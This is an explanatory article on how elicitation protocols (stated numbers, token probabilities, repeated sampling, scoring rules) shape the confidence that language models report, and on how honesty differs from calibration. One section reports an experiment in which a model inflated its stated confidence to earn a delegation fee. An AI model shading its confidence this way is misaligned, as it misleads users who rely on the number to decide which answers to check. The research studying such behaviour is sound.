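# How the way of asking shapes the uncertainty a language model reports

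## What would make a report of uncertainty honest?

Confidence elicitation means getting a person or a machine to put a number on how likely an answer is to be right. Forecasters, psychologists and economists have studied it in people for decades. Computer scientists now study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. A language model can give a wrong answer in the same assured tone as a right one. If users could trust a model's stated confidence, they could use it to decide which answers to check.

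In one case from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a user complained of stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answered "appendicitis". The word took three tokens, with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and nearly 1. Averaging these gives a confidence of 76%, while multiplying them gives the probability of producing the whole word, 31%. In 15 repeated samples, the model answered appendicitis 10 times and some form of gastroenteritis 5 times, a sampling agreement of 67%. When the prompt asked for an analysis and then a score, the model stated a confidence of 60.

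All of these numbers are for the same answer from the same model. They differ because the elicitation protocol changed. This protocol is the full procedure for getting a number from a model or a person, including the question, the response format, the context, the way of reading off the result and any reward. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) states that such signals "are not interchangeable". Before asking which number is honest, we have to decide what an honest number would match.

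### Chance, belief and report

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that people call "confidence" in everyday talk: the true probability of an outcome given the evidence, the belief an agent forms about it, and the probability the agent reports when asked. In the medical case, the true probability is the share of patients with exactly these complaints who have appendicitis. The belief is whatever probability guides what the system does, such as whether it sends the patient to hospital at once or asks another question first. The report is the system's answer of 60.

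It is hard to define what it would mean for a language model to hold a belief. Yamin and colleagues ask only whether a model acts as if it held one, which requires no claim about experience or understanding. There is some evidence that models act this way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its token probabilities as a measure of confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The model abstained on 57% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty of the questions did. It became more likely to answer than to abstain once that confidence passed about 77%.

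The same team then intervened inside Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They added or subtracted a pattern of activity that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence trials. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something inside the model functions as a belief. But the researchers selected the trials by the margin between the best answer and the abstain option, so the pattern may reflect both confidence and a simple inclination to abstain.

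Token probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict whether the language model would abstain, even when the statistical model already included the other. The two correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each captures only part of the information in the language model's internal state. If so, no single number in the appendicitis case is the model's belief.

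A report of uncertainty is honest when it matches the belief behind it, and distorted when it doesn't. If the belief itself differs from the actual chance, that is an error, but the report can still be honest. For example, a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis and tells the patient she is sure is mistaken but honest.

### Why a report departs from the belief

One cause is lack of access, where the information exists inside the model but the process that writes the number does not use it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this in open models of seven to eight billion parameters, using linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over repeated attempts, and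 another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in the model's activity (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the stated number made little use of the signal about accuracy.

Miao and Ungar take this as a failure of readout. That inference is weakened by a general problem with probes that Yamin and colleagues raise. Researchers train a probe on labels they supply, so it can extract information that the model never uses, and such information is not a belief in the sense above. Models also have some access to their internal evaluations. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), they mostly retrieve the stated number from an evaluation they have already formed and stored, which contains a good deal of information that token probabilities do not.

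Habits left by training are another cause. Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that ordinary exams have the same flaw, since a student who leaves a blank scores no better than one who bluffs. After millions of answers scored this way, a model may state high confidence everywhere, without any calculation about the particular question or user.

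A respondent shades a report by moving it away from their belief because the changed report brings a greater reward. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) isolates shading in an experiment. A user decides whether to hand a task to a model or do the work herself, and the model earns a fee whenever she hands it over, even if the model then fails. The experimenters told the model its true probability of success on each task, which removed both error and lack of access. The model still signalled high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. It also estimated what each signal would earn, and in 95% of the cases where its estimates differed, it sent the signal with the higher estimate, which habit alone would not explain.

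On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 inside it. The fee added 9 points, but this is a difference between two reports, and the one made outside the game may not match what the model believed. The fee also existed only as words in a prompt. The experiment shows that a model can distort its stated confidence when someone spells out a motive, but not how often this happens when nobody does.

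A model with 60% confidence in an answer might report 95% because it is shading its report or because it lacks access to its own belief. The report looks the same either way, and when nobody can observe the belief directly, it takes special tests to tell the causes apart. The remedies differ, since changing the payoffs may stop a model from shading but won't give it access it lacks.

### Calibrated is not the same as honest

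Most research on model confidence compares reports with outcomes, because researchers can check outcomes. Its central concept is calibration, meaning that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Calibration and honesty can each occur without the other.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It is 90% confident in half of its answers and gets 90 of those right, and it is 30% confident in the other half and gets 30 right. If it reports 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 200 answers are right, but none of its reports are honest, because none match its actual confidence. Now suppose a model is 90% confident in all 200 answers, acts accordingly and reports 90%, but gets only 120 right. Its reports are all honest but poorly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call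 such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

Three measures recur in this literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

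AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help to pick out errors, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over answers; lower is better. Applied to the examples, with a candid version of the first model added for comparison, they give:

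| Model | Honest? | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 90% or 30%, reports its belief | Yes | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Believes 90% or 30%, always reports 60% | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Believes 90% throughout, reports 90%, 60% right | Yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

ECE does not distinguish the candid model from the one that hides everything it knows about individual answers. AUROC and the Brier score do, but neither gives the honest, mistaken model a better score than the dishonest one. None of the three compares what a model reports with what it believes.

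The measures can still be informative when read together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward on questions that require combining several passages. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. After training, its ECE was 0.37, its Brier score 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer and was wrong 37% of the time would get the same values. On six other sets of questions, the training left accuracy about the same and raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

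AUROC has the most direct practical meaning. Yona and colleagues found published values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but it then also withheld 52% of its correct ones. They propose comparing stated confidence with the model's internal state, which they define by how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. This makes honesty measurable, but it treats something close to sampling agreement as the model's belief. By that standard, the honest report in the appendicitis case was about 67%.

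Calibration also makes a poor target, because a forecaster can improve it by lying. Suppose she must predict 100 tosses of a fair coin, then six events that she knows will not happen. She reports 50% for each toss, and 53 land heads, so her 50% bin is three points off. If she also reports 50% for the six events, the bin contains 53 successes in 106 forecasts and her ECE falls to zero. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses a similar construction.

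The problem is general. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved that under the standard calibration measures, a forecaster who replaces all her predictions with their average never looks worse calibrated, whatever the outcomes, and often looks better. They also constructed a measure without this defect.

### A score that the truth minimises

The Brier score lacks the defect too, and the proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be the respondent's belief that the answer is right and *q* the number reported. With probability *p* the answer is right and the loss is (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the loss is *q*². The expected loss is

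L(*q*) = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is negative below *p*, zero at *p* and positive above it. The loss is therefore least at *q* = *p* and nowhere else. Expanding the expression shows what a misreport costs:

L(*q*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects the respondent's own uncertainty, and no choice of report can reduce it. The other term, the squared distance between report and belief, is the extra loss the respondent expects from misreporting. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same split. Small departures from the belief add little to the expected loss. A respondent who believes 80% expects to lose 0.16 by reporting 80%, 0.17 by reporting 70% and 0.20 by reporting 100%.

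A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual belief always gives an expected score at least as good as any other report would, and strictly proper if it always gives a better one. The *p* in the proof is the respondent's belief, which may be inaccurate. The honest but mistaken model in the table has the worst Brier score of the three, yet given its belief, it could not have expected a better score from any other report. The proof also assumes that the respondent cares only about the average score. This assumption fails if the respondent is risk-averse, and economists have designed payment schemes to get around that problem.

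Not every plausible rule passes. A natural idea is to pay the respondent the probability she gave to whatever happened: *q* if the answer is right and 1 − *q* if it is wrong. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses this linear score as its example of a rule that is not proper. The expected payment is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*

which is a straight line in *q*. For any belief above one half the line slopes upward, so the best report is 100%. For any belief below one half the best report is 0.

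| Report, when the belief is 80% | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Under the linear score, even a slight exaggeration of confidence improves the expected score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes an event is 60% likely but reports 65%. Her expected loss falls from 0.48 to 0.47 under absolute error, which is the linear score written as a loss, but rises from 0.24 to 0.2425 under the Brier score.

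The word "strictly" also matters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a rule that checks only whether the report fell on the correct side of one half. No report has a better expected score than the honest one under that rule, but someone who believes 55% can report 99% and expect the same score. A correctness-only reward is an extreme case because it ignores the reported number, so every report earns the same reward as an honest one. The reward that Damani and colleagues gave their Qwen model did not penalize it for claiming certainty about every answer.

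## How are stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated samples turned into a confidence?

To apply a scoring rule, researchers need a number for a language model's confidence in its answer. They can ask the model to state one, calculate one from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or sample many answers and count how often the same one comes back.

An invented example can go through all three protocols. A user asks who wrote the novel *Middlemarch*. The right answer is George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. Suppose that a model replies with a bare name, and that it has these probabilities of giving each one:

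| Answer | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| George Eliot | 54% |
| Mary Ann Evans | 26% |
| Charlotte Brontë | 14% |
| George Sand | 6% |

The model puts 80% of its probability on the right author, split between her two names. On this occasion it answers "George Eliot".

### Asking for a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. To their knowledge, no model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words before. Their training examples paired each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. A correct "10 × 10 = 100" could carry a low confidence because GPT-3 did badly at two-digit multiplication in general.

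*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did without the extra training and requested the probability in the prompt. It used chatbots such as GPT-4, which developers had already tuned on human feedback. The one-step prompt asks for a "best guess and the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". The two-step prompt asks for the guess alone, then for the probability after the model has answered. In the invented example, the model answers the one-step prompt with "George Eliot" and 0.95.

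Asking for an answer and a confidence number in the same request can affect the answer as well as the number. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, warn that it may change the model's reasoning and lower its accuracy in mathematics. Asking for the number later avoids this, because the model has already answered. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate request for a whole number from 0 to 100, then divides it by 100 in code. The prompt explains that 0 means almost no chance of being right, 70 means moderate confidence and 100 means total certainty. The definition of 70 is questionable, because a model that follows it will write 70 whenever "moderately confident" seems the right phrase, whatever share of such answers is correct.

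A prompt can also ask for several guesses. Tian and colleagues had models give *k* guesses with a probability for each, and kept the one with the highest probability. They took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The invented model might now give George Eliot 0.85 and Charlotte Brontë 0.10. The prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1 or less, so a model could also give two rival authors 0.8 each.

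Other prompts offer a list of phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which researchers convert into numbers. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions. One used a survey of what 123 people took the phrases to mean. The other used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, so if 60% of its "likely" answers were right, "likely" counted as 60%. In the second method the researchers do the calibrating, so a good result is weak evidence that the model itself used the phrases to mean those probabilities. Lin and colleagues assigned five words to five equal intervals and converted each word to the midpoint of its interval. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", which suggests that the words got their meaning from the training.

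Numeric scales need converting too. For a report *c* on a scale from *l* to *u*, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, compute

confidence = (*c* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

so 17 on a scale from 0 to 20 becomes 85%, and 90 on a scale from 60 to 100 becomes 75%. The formula assumes that the model uses the whole scale. In fact each of their six main models put at least 78% of its reports on just three values of the 0–100 scale, and when the scale began at 60, reports still clustered near the top. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varies the noun as well, asking for a "probability" in some prompts and a "confidence" in others.

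Even a written number can be turned into a confidence in more than one way. Suppose a model would write 90 with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4. Taking the more likely number gives 90, while averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives 74. Lin and colleagues used such a weighted average over the top five tokens when they gave GPT-3 examples in the prompt instead of training it.

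### Reading the answer's tokens

At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The likelihood of a whole answer *s*, made of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(*s* | *x*) = p(*s*₁ | *x*) × p(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁) × … × p(*s*ₙ | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

In the example, "George" has a probability of 0.60, and "Eliot" has a probability of 0.90 after "George". Multiplying the two gives "George Eliot" a probability of 0.54. The remaining 0.06 of the 0.60 goes to "George Sand".

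Each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so long answers come out looking doubtful. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35. The usual correction is the geometric mean:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

This gives 0.9 for the ten-token answer and √0.54, or 73%, for "George Eliot". For the three tokens of "appendicitis" in the medical case, it would give 68%, between the product (31%) and the plain average (76%). *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that the correction has little theoretical justification. It assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes false.

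Long reasoning makes a confidence aggregated from token probabilities harder to interpret. One method multiplies the probabilities of only those reasoning tokens that bear on the answer. Li and colleagues kept the same tokens but replaced all their probabilities with a single constant, and calibration generally improved. The product was apparently useful mainly because it shrinks as the number of selected tokens grows.

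Researchers can also feed a model an answer it did not produce and read off the probabilities it assigns to that answer, a technique called forced decoding. These probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer, such as the bare question or a prompt that also asks for a confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) therefore require that the stated confidence, the token probability and the judgement of correctness in a comparison all concern the same answer. Scoring the dataset's reference answer breaks this rule, because the model may have given a different one.

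A deeper problem is that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that if a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability even when the model has no uncertainty about the claim itself. In the example, the 26% on "Mary Ann Evans" lowers the probability of "George Eliot", although both answers are right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found two ways around this. With multiple-choice questions, they let the model answer with a letter, so that each option had only one wording. For open questions, they put the model's answer into a new prompt as a "proposed answer" and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability of the first label:

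P(True) = p("(A)" | question, proposed answer)

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Suppose it is 88% for "George Eliot". Different wordings of the answer don't split this probability, because the model is choosing between two labels. But the number depends on what the prompt contains. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Including twenty examples improved the calibration. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

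P(True) is a hybrid of stated confidence and token probability, and researchers classify it differently. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* groups it with stated confidence because the model is judging its own answer, while Lin and colleagues group it with token probabilities because the number comes from them. When Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, they estimated P(True) by asking the model repeatedly and counting how often it chose "True".

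### Counting repeated answers

Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the commonest final answer. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics. The winner's share of the samples can then serve as a confidence:

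sampling agreement = (samples that give the commonest answer) / *n*

Suppose ten samples from the invented model give George Eliot five times, Mary Ann Evans twice, Charlotte Brontë twice and George Sand once. The agreement is 50% if only identical strings count as the same answer, and 70% if George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans, two names for the same author, count together.

Wang and colleagues' method needed answers that a program could match exactly, such as numbers. Kuhn and colleagues extended the idea to free text by grouping answers with the same meaning. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model does the checking. On 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right more than 92% of the time. They then added up the probabilities within each group *c* and calculated the entropy over the groups, a measure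 of how widely the probability is spread:

p(*c* | *x*) = Σ p(*s* | *x*), summed over the answers *s* in group *c*

semantic entropy = −Σ p(*c* | *x*) log p(*c* | *x*), summed over the groups

The entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing. If we take shares of the ten samples as probabilities and use natural logarithms, the entropy in the example is 1.22 over the four names and 0.80 over the three authors.

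The original formula needs token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, could not get these for GPT-4 at the time, so they used each group's share of the samples instead, as in the example. This version performed about as well on models where they could try both. The grouping can go wrong, though. In their tests, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the method put these answers in separate groups and classed the model as uncertain even though its answers were consistent.

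Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question rather than about any one answer to it, and it is not a probability. Ranking questions by their semantic entropy is enough to compute an AUROC, but computing an ECE or a Brier score requires first converting it to a scale from 0 to 1.

Sampling agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle repeated samples are identical and agreement is 100% on every question. At higher temperatures, agreement reflects both the model's uncertainty and the researcher's choice of temperature.

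Researchers can also combine asking and sampling. In the framework of *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), they choose a prompt, a way of drawing several responses, and a rule that turns the responses into a single answer with a confidence.

### What each number is a probability of

| Protocol | Invented result | What the number measures | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
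| Stated confidence | 95% | What the model offers as its chance of being right | Text only | A few tokens, or a second request |
| Likelihood (product) | 54% | The chance of producing this exact wording | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Geometric mean | 73% | A typical probability per token, not the chance of any event | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | 88% | The chance of labelling the answer "True" | Token probabilities | One short request |
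| Sampling agreement | 70% | The chance of giving this answer again, in any wording | Text only | Ten answers, plus comparisons |

Some of the spread in these results is due to chance. With many more samples, the agreement would settle near 80%, the model's total probability for the right author. The gap between 80% and the likelihood of 54% would remain, because the 80% is split between two names for the author and the likelihood counts only one. If the answer were a single letter given immediately after the question, and the temperature left the model's probabilities unchanged, the share of samples giving a letter would converge to that letter's token probability.

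Reasoning separates the two again. If a model writes out a chain of reasoning *r* before its answer *a*, the probability of reaching that answer is an average over all the chains it might have written:

p(*a* | *x*) = Σ p(*r* | *x*) × p(*a* | *x*, *r*), summed over the chains *r*

Agreement among repeated samples estimates how likely the model is to reach an answer across all the reasoning chains it could write. The token probability of the final answer measures only how likely that answer is after the one chain the model wrote. It can be close to 1 because the reasoning has just arrived at that answer, even if half of the other chains would have led to different answers. Li and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty about a question and uncertainty about one line of reasoning as separate quantities.

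The stated 95% comes instead from a stored evaluation, which models mostly draw on when they write a number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* locates this evaluation just after the answer. The last position before the answer, where the model computes its first answer token, carried only a weak signal of confidence and had no causal effect on the stated number.

None of these numbers has to match the chance of being right. A model that learned a false fact from its training data may repeat it in every sample, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help in that case. Likelihood and agreement between samples can also be low when the model is right, if a question has many right answers. Lin and colleagues' test set includes requests such as naming any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that chose evenly among them would always be right, but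 each answer would have a likelihood of about 2% and repeated samples would rarely agree. A stated confidence or P(True) could still be near 100%.

Which protocol people use often depends on their access to the model. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* compares, 11 need only the model's text and 16 need its internal probabilities, which companies do not always release. Sampling works with text alone but multiplies the computation for an answer by the number of samples. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, which require little computation compared with generating the answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

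Longer texts need more work because a paragraph can be partly right. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that most research still focuses on single questions, although models increasingly carry out tasks with many steps.

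The protocol also affects what a scoring rule measures. "George Eliot" is correct, so the Brier loss is 0.0025 for the stated 95%, 0.09 for the sampling agreement and 0.21 for the likelihood. The proof that an honest report has the lowest expected loss assumes a respondent who chooses which number to report. In the table, only the stated confidence is chosen this way. Researchers compute the other numbers from the model's probabilities or behaviour, and a poor score for these may only mean that the researchers treated the probability of a particular wording, or of a repeated answer, as the probability of being right.

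## How much does the number change when only the protocol changes?

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 compared a model's stated confidence with confidence calculated from its probabilities or repeated answers, and they disagreed about which was better. Tian and colleagues found that stated numbers were usually better calibrated. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token probability more accurate on all four models tested. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* found that agreement among repeated samples outperformed stated numbers. The studies' protocols differed much more than their models did. All three tested some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so a difference in models is not enough to explain the conflict.

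### Three comparisons that measured different things

The "model probability" that Tian and colleagues compared with stated confidence was sampling agreement. Several of their models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, this measure had an ECE of 0.14, against 0.07 for stated confidence. The two measures were almost equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and for GPT-4 sampling agreement was slightly better. The advantage of stated confidence was therefore mainly that its numbers were closer to the actual accuracy.

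*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* also compares stated confidence with sampling agreement, but has GPT-3.5 reason step by step before each answer. On grade-school mathematics, the AUROC was 0.55 for the stated number and 0.93 for agreement among five samples. The averages over five sets of questions were 0.56 and 0.73. But when GPT-3.5 gave several guesses with a probability for each, the average ECE of its stated numbers was 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement. The two studies hardly conflict on calibration, which was the main concern of Tian and colleagues.

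Ni and colleagues did use token probabilities, but their models could state only "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers converted token probability into the same two categories, using a cut-off tuned on a fifth of the questions, and counted how often each signal matched whether the answer was correct. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, token probability matched on 73% of questions and the stated word on 45%. However, the model answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so a rule that marked every answer "uncertain" would have matched on 70%. Tuning could adjust the cut-off to this low accuracy, whereas the model's choice of word was not tuned. This does not explain the whole result, because for ChatGPT token probability matched on 67% of questions and the stated word on 53%, while the same blanket rule would have matched on 58%.

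### One answer read in three contexts

Kim and Kang removed these differences by changing only the text that came before an answer. They tested five open chat models of seven to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. The models first answered under the one-step prompt from Tian and colleagues, which asks for a guess and a probability. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong fixed. They fed the answer back to the model that wrote it in three contexts and measured the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in each.

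| Signal, averaged over the 20 combinations | Mean value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability in the original prompt, after "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence, the same throughout | not given | 0.433 | 0.702 |

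Stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability after the bare question, but worse in the original prompt. The AUROC gap between the two signals changed by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap of 0.145 after the bare question. The ECE gap changed by 0.287, compared with an original gap of 0.304. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations under each metric, counting only switches where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

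In all 20 combinations, token probability had a higher AUROC in the original prompt than after the bare question. Rescaling the token probabilities could not have produced this change, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers.

ECE is harder to interpret. The average ECE of token probability was almost the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308), even though the average probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% in the original prompt. The probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high in the original prompt. If a model gets 40% of its answers right, an average of 15% is 25 points too low and an average of 73% is 33 points too high. If it gets 60% right, the errors are 45 and 13 points. Consistent with this, token probability was better calibrated in the original prompt in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above one half, and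 in none where it was below. Choosing harder questions can therefore change which context appears better calibrated.

### The instruction to answer briefly

Kim and Kang rebuilt the original prompt piece by piece to see which parts mattered. With only the question in the prompt and "Guess:" at the start of the reply, token probability had an AUROC of 0.611. An instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.719, and the rest of the output template raised it to 0.759. Adding the request for a probability barely changed the AUROC (0.757) but raised the mean token probability from 0.663 to 0.732. The size of each effect depends on the order in which the pieces are added, but the instruction to give a short guess had the largest effect on AUROC in both orders they report.

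A likely explanation is that chat models tend to reply in full sentences. If a user asks only who wrote *Middlemarch*, the model may well begin with "The novel", so "George" is an improbable first token even if the model is certain of the author. When the prompt asks for a short guess, the alternatives to "George" are mostly other names, so its probability more closely reflects uncertainty about the author. Two other results fit this explanation. The effect was weaker in base models, which have not had chat training, although many of them ignored the requested format and Kim and Kang had to drop those answers. The effect was also small when models chose among lettered options and every prompt asked for a letter only.

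Another reason the probabilities are high in the original prompt is that the models wrote their answers there by taking the most likely token at each step. When Kim and Kang used the original prompt to score answers that the same models had written under a different prompt, the average token probability was 0.187 lower. When they scored both sets of answers after the bare question instead, the results were about the same.

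Other choices made less difference. Changing how token probabilities are combined moved the ECE gap by about 0.05 or 0.06, and changing the formula for calibration error moved it by at most 0.027. Stricter grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer, moved the gap by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt.

Larger models were no more stable. In three Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the context moved the ECE gap by 0.34 to 0.36 and the AUROC gap by 0.27 to 0.30, more than the average for the smaller models. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before they answer, so the size of the effect in the most widely used systems is unknown.

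Kim and Kang's experiment can't directly explain why the 2023 and 2024 studies disagreed, because only Ni and colleagues read token probabilities. Ni and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a short answer and a confidence, the kind of context in which Kim and Kang found that token probability ranks answers best. Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen methods in total and fully described the context for eleven. Six of these eleven took their probability or samples from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five from one that did.

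### What stated confidence responds to

Kim and Kang also tested the stated probability by writing an answer they chose after "Guess:" and letting the model add only the probability. When they supplied the answer the model had already given, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination, so the procedure itself had little effect.

Changing the form of a correct answer affected the models' confidence more than replacing it with a plausible wrong one. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list. A correct answer in its standard form received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 46% of pairs the two received exactly the same number. On the trivia questions, the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the right one in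 its alternative form. Confidence did fall for absurd answers, averaging 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to some other question.

On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompt did not say who had written the answers, so the model may just have still found its own answer convincing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) varies the apparent author by placing the same answer either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message. Models are more confident when the answer appears to be theirs, though the question also changes from "your answer" to "the answer", which may contribute to the difference.

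### Scales, labels and round numbers

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, models from 2023 mostly gave numbers between 80 and 100, in multiples of five. Newer models do much the same. Dai and Wang found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reported 95 on 42% of questions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

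Reports still clustered on round numbers when the scale had unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the reports were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the reports fell clearly outside the range. This suggests that familiarity with certain numbers partly determines the report, regardless of how the model evaluates its answer.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model they tested did better than on 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2 on a test of general knowledge, the ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054. Much of that gain comes from the way ECE sorts answers into bins. When each bin holds the same number of answers, the ECE falls only from 0.051 to 0.048. A separate measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also improved, but only from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means that no available information is lost.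 Oddly, GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the grade-school mathematics problems in these experiments, while the older GPT-4 solved 94% in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. Something in the set-up may have held the newer model back, so the advantage of the 0–20 scale needs replication.

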